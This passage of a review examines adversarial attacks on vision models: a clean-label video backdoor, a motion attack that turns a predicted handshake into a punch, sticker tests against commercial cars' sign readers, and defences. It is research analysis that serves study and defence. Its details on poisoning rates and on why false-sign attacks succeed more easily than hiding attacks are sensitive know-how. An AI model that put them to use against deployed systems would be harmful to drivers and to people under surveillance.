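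An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need to find a new perturbation for each video. Zhao and colleagues studied a backdoor that leaves the training labels correct, so someone checking the data would find, for example, videos of people applying eye make-up labelled "ApplyEyeMakeup". Correct labels make the attack harder, because the model can learn the class from its real content and ignore the trigger.

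An existing attack designed for images succeeded only 1.1% of the time on the video dataset UCF-101. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a combination of obstacles, including the size of the videos and the small number of examples per class. Their tests suggest that the number of classes mattered more than the video format, since the same attack succeeded 47.2% of the time on ten UCF-101 classes, compared with 25.2% on ten classes of ordinary photographs.

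Their solution was to optimise the trigger. Using a model trained on clean data, they adjusted a 20-by-20-pixel square in the corner of the picture until it pushed the model's predictions for videos of every other class towards the target class. They then slightly perturbed some of the target class's training videos to weaken their natural features, and added the square. A model trained on this data should rely more on the trigger.

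Poisoning 30% of one class, or 0.3% of the whole dataset, gave a success rate of 82.2%. Rates for ten target classes ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%, and accuracy on clean videos did not noticeably fall. The optimised trigger accounted for most of the success, reaching 61.1% without the extra perturbation, while a fixed pattern scored zero with or without it. Success fell almost to zero when the whole class was poisoned, perhaps because the model no longer learned the natural features that the trigger imitates.

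The backdoor was weaker against models that also use optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames. In a test with 70% of the class poisoned, the trigger worked 68.5% of the time on the colour network, 15.2% on the optical-flow network and 54.7% on the two combined. The team designed the trigger for colour values, so the test doesn't show how well a trigger designed for movement would work.

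Random cropping and similar changes to the training videos, used as a defence, reduced the attack's success rate to 56.3%. Another defence, spectral signatures, looks for training examples with unusual internal features. It removed 28 of the 30 poisoned videos. Zhao and colleagues respond that their attack can succeed more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. But the full attack poisons only 0.3%, so this does not show that the two remaining videos would be enough for the attack to work.

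Neural Cleanse, which inspects the finished model instead of the data, missed the backdoor. It tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change. A defender with the training videos therefore had a much better chance of detecting the backdoor than one who had only downloaded the model.

### Turning a handshake into a punch

Koren and colleagues attacked models that take one person's movement as a sequence of stick figures and predict a second person's response in the same form. A targeted attack therefore has to change the whole predicted movement, frame by frame, instead of a single label.

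Their attack adjusts the input so that the predicted response is close to a chosen one, such as a punch. A second term in the loss penalises joints that jump between frames, so that large changes build up gradually. The team used about 300 recorded interactions between pairs of people, with 15 joints per person, and altered only the depth of each joint (its distance from the sensor). In their main example, small changes to a recorded handshake made the model respond with a punch. They also turned the response to a punch into a handshake.

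They tested two models: TCN, which applies filters along the time axis, and DeepGRU, which processes frames in order and retains information from earlier ones. With white-box access, the attack reached 100% success for almost every target response on both models. It needed depth changes of up to 0.225 to 0.3 against DeepGRU and 0.375 to 0.45 against TCN, on a scale that runs to 7.8125. These changes are roughly 3% to 6% of the scale, but they could be large relative to a body because the scale measures distance from the sensor. If the scale covered ten metres, a 5% change would shift an elbow by half a metre.

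Attacks transferred better from TCN to DeepGRU than the other way around. At the larger perturbation sizes, movements altered to fool TCN also fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost all targets. Movements altered to fool DeepGRU fooled TCN about 30% of the time on average, regardless of perturbation size. Koren and colleagues suspect that attacks built on DeepGRU often fail on TCN because they were not designed to get past its filters. They did not test this, and they leave open why attacks built on TCN transfer so well.

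The success rates also depend on how close a predicted movement must be to the target to count as a punch or a kick. To set this threshold, the team showed 82 people, including computer science staff and students, responses produced by attacks of increasing strength. The judges picked the weakest attack whose response they recognised as the target action. The judges covered five of the eight target actions, and the team used an average threshold for the other three. Opinions differed widely for some actions. For the handshake, 44 judges chose the third-weakest attack and 14 chose the strongest. The judges rated only the model's responses, so their answers do not show whether the altered input movements would look natural to a person.

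Koren and colleagues imagine intruders disarming an AI security guard, or a passenger keeping an AI ticket inspector away. They did not use a robot, and nobody acted out the altered movements. Acting them out would require a person to control the depth of 15 joints in every frame and a sensor to record the result accurately. The team thinks it extremely unlikely that someone would move this way by accident.

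## Would these attacks work against deployed systems?

All four teams attacked research models rather than complete commercial products, and each assumed the attacker had some form of access that could be hard to get in practice.

| Attack | What the attacker has to be able to do | What the team attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | Know the model's architecture and put a printed pattern in view of a camera | A still-image classifier, using phone photos |
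| V-BAD | Submit altered clips hundreds or thousands of times, read the top label's probability each time and control every pixel | Classifiers for short recorded clips |
| Video backdoor | Know the architecture, obtain the training data and add altered videos to it | Video classifiers trained on the poisoned data |
| Interaction attack | Change joint positions after a sensor has recorded them | Two models that predict a stick figure's movements |

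AdvCam needs the least access to the system, since the attacker only has to place something in the scene. Duan and colleagues draw the broadest conclusions. Their introduction describes a self-driving car misreading a stained stop sign, and they write that AdvCam "poses ubiquitous threats for current DNNs-based systems". But they did not test it on a car or on a model with a different architecture. If the manufacturer kept its design secret, an attacker would need the attack to work across architectures.

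The backdoor's requirements could be realistic for some developers. Zhao and colleagues point to people who download models from an untrusted party or train them on data from unreliable sources. The attacker does not need to know the other training settings. However, the team always pasted the trigger into the bottom right corner of the picture. A real object would change position and size as it moved in front of a camera, and the experiments do not show whether such an object could set off the backdoor.

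The interaction attack seems furthest from practical use. It can change the depth of each joint separately, which may make a limb longer or shorter than the person's real one. Earlier attacks on movement models limited changes in joint angles, speed and acceleration, but Koren and colleagues left such limits to future work. A deployed system could probably reject some of the altered movements by checking whether limb lengths stay constant.

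### Tests on commercial cars

The most direct evidence about commercial products comes from tests of traffic sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 against stickers designed to stop a car from detecting a sign. They did not test AdvCam, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

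The team chose three attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: SIB, FTE and a version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 designed for object detectors. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better. The team designed stickers against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put them on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Of the four cars, one recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector.

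The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in similar afternoon light. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign but just as it passes a speed limit sign, because the new limit applies from there.

| Attack | Transfer success in its original paper | Combinations in which it fooled a commercial car |
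|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Success on research models poorly predicted success on cars. FTE had the highest transfer rate, and its original paper reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed in every combination tested here.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. That car's stop sign recognition was therefore more vulnerable to these two attacks than the research models in the original papers. The team informed all the manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which car was which.

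The low overall success rate calls for some caution, because an attack that works half the time would still fail three runs in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

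### How a stored detection changes the odds

Three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had passed its position, a behavior Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. The car behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

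With this design, a sticker can hide a sign only if it works at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. Suppose there are m such moments, and the sticker works with probability x at each one, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

xᵐ

If the sticker works 90% of the time and there are ten moments, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, because the car then stores the false sign. Its chance of success is

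1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If this attack works only 10% of the time at each of ten moments, it still succeeds about 65% of the time.

The number of moments is m = d/(vt), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. A car at 30 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. Ten moments would therefore mean that storing a detection takes roughly a fifth of a second, but the team knows only that one second is enough.

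Wang and colleagues used this model to reassess attacks with printed signs outdoors. Even against the detector it was designed for, RP2's success varied greatly with distance. It hid the stop sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. Against six other research detectors, RP2, SIB and FTE on average hid the sign in 39.1% of frames, and for the whole approach an estimated 12.6% of the time.

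SIB's attack that makes a false sign appear had a much higher estimated success rate over a whole approach than its hiding attack. Against the detector they were designed for, the estimates were 87.6% for the false sign and 45.1% for hiding, even though hiding fooled about three times as many frames. Against other detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding. These estimates come from research models, because the team did not test false signs on the four cars.

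Spatial memorization probably explains only part of the low success rate on cars. The only car the attacks fooled was one that stored signs, and the car that did not store them resisted all six attacks on it. The tests were also run at 5 mph, which gives a car six times as many chances to detect a sign as at 30 mph. In the worked example, this would cut the probability of hiding the sign from 35% at 30 mph to about 0.2% at 5 mph. Hiding attacks could therefore do better at normal road speeds than in these tests.

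The results at different moments are also unlikely to be independent. A sign looks much the same from 20 metres as from 19, so a sticker that works at one distance will often work at the next. If the results at all ten moments always matched, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. Real cases probably lie between these figures and the ones from the formulas.

### What this means for AdvCam's sign tests

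AdvCam's wood texture, which the classifier labelled "street sign", resembles an attack that makes a false sign appear, but the experiment does not show that the texture could make a car display one. A car has to detect a particular sign, such as a stop sign or a 25 mph limit, before it can display anything, and "street sign" is a broader category. If the texture could cause such a detection, one brief misdetection might be enough in a car with spatial memorization, which remembers signs it has detected. AdvCam's unreported success rate on photos would then matter less.

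The stained sign that the classifier labelled "barbershop" is closer to a hiding attack. A car's sign reader is unlikely to have a category for barbershops, so the attacker would want it to miss the sign. The stain would have to work at nearly every distance to do that, so the unreported success rate is crucial. AdvCam also performed weakly against object detectors in Fang and colleagues' test, which makes the attack less likely to succeed.

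A stain might instead make a car mistake one sign for another. Wang and colleagues left such attacks to future work but noted that their effect would depend on whether a later detection replaces an earlier one. If it does not, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work just before the car passes it. With a stop sign, the driver might see the correct and incorrect signs alternately or together.

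### Physical tests in which attacks did better

An earlier experiment on a real car found a much higher success rate. In a 2019 study from the automotive security unit of Harman, a car electronics supplier, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*). They used only shades of grey for the changes, which they thought people might mistake for wear or sun damage. That makes their attack the most similar to AdvCam's stains of those tested on a commercial car, although they judged by eye how visible the changes were.

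The team created about 1,500 candidates using their own classifiers. They displayed each one on a television, photographed it from different positions and ran the photos through a different classifier. They kept about 100 that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the positions where it could read the original sign, then chose by hand which of these to print.

On a test track, the researchers drove a car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign reader. About 40% of the signs fooled it, and those signs worked on almost every lap. If the car did not react to a sign, the researchers counted that as a failure, although it would be a success for a hiding attack. The sign reader sometimes froze for about a minute, which they counted as a success.

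The 40% figure applies only to signs that had passed a demanding selection, so it doesn't measure how often a typical altered sign would work. But a real attacker could select signs the same way, without access to the car. Wang and colleagues tested only 12 attack designs, so their 6.67% may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. The 2019 result comes from one older car and may not apply to current ones.

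More recent papers also report high success rates in physical tests, but against separate detection models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car with printed camouflage film. They had designed the pattern in a simulator against four detectors, chosen because their responses to changes differed widely.

| Detectors | Success in the simulator | Success on the scale model |
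|---|---|---|
| The four used to design the pattern | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Other vision transformers, a newer type of network | 79.99% | 70.63% |

The attack's success rate fell by about ten percentage points when the team moved from the simulator to a real object. The attack also worked on detectors it was not designed for, which is stronger evidence of transfer than AdvCam's test with two copies of one network. But Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. A driving system might still act on a less confident detection, especially if it found the same object in several frames or with another sensor.

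In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch against two detectors at once. In digital tests on a standard photo collection, it reduced the average precision of three detectors to 28.3, compared with 50.5 for a plain white patch. The researchers describe their physical success rates as high, but they show only example pictures from those tests and report no numbers.

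### Judging the whole system

A camera system usually does more than run a detector on single pictures. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue in their review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that an attack's success in single frames is not enough to judge the risk. A surveillance system may follow people from frame to frame, so it can recover someone's identity after missing them briefly. It may also use thermal cameras at night, which makes tests with ordinary colour pictures less informative.

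To hide its wearer from a surveillance system, AdvCam's jersey logo would have to keep working as the person moved. Its printed colours alone might also have little effect on a thermal camera.

Extra stages can also give an attacker new targets. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that make a tracking system swap two people's identities or follow someone who isn't there. Such an error can last much longer than a missed detection in one frame. They recommend testing attacks over time and at different distances, using all of the system's sensors and a realistic object such as clothing.

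Research on self-driving cars gives similar reasons for caution. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70% of detections to fail but had no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

Their own experiments used small research robots that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, steering directly from the output of one neural network with one camera. Each attack began five seconds into the run and lasted eight seconds. When a projector displayed false lane lines on the track, the robots steered far off their normal course. The robots had no other sensors to contradict the camera and no special defences, so these results do not show that the same projection would work on a commercial car.

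### Attacking a working video system

V-BAD would be easiest to use against a service that classifies uploaded clips, because the attacker controls the file. The service would also have to return a probability with its top label, because the method Jiang and colleagues published does not work with the label alone.

The number of queries could be another obstacle. At one query per second, V-BAD's average targeted attack would take about 10 to 23 hours per clip, and its average untargeted attack would take about three minutes to an hour. A service could limit submissions or look for long series of nearly identical clips. Transfer attacks such as FeatureFool avoid this problem, but they still require control of the pixels.

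A service could also process each clip before classifying it. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence of this kind called SecVid. It first converts the video into a form in which most values are zero or nearly zero, which spreads out the perturbation. It then rounds the remaining values to the nearest ones in a small fixed set, which destroys many of the fine differences that an attack depends on. Finally, it reconstructs the video.

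Song and colleagues tested SecVid on two research classifiers, I3D and C3D. Against five attacks, including two versions of GEO-TRAP, it gave better accuracy than seven other defences. It slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary videos and made classification take 1.71 to 4.40 times as long, which could be a serious problem for a live system. They did not test it against V-BAD.

An earlier defence, AdvIT, checks whether neighbouring frames are consistent. Song and colleagues say AdvIT is less effective against newer attacks whose perturbations change smoothly over time. V-BAD takes its pattern from image models one frame at a time, so a consistency check might be more likely to detect it.

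V-BAD would be much harder to use against a live camera. The method repeatedly tests changes to the same clip, but a live scene keeps changing. V-BAD also gives each frame a different perturbation, which a fixed printed pattern cannot reproduce. The attacker would have to alter the video between the camera and the model, which requires access to the system.

Nguyen and colleagues studied attackers who already had such access to their robots. PGD changed the steering, but calculating a new perturbation for each frame greatly slowed the robot's processing. Directly overwriting the steering commands produced large, consistent errors with almost no extra computation. If an intruder's access to the live video also extended to the controls, overwriting the commands might therefore be a simpler way to cause harm.
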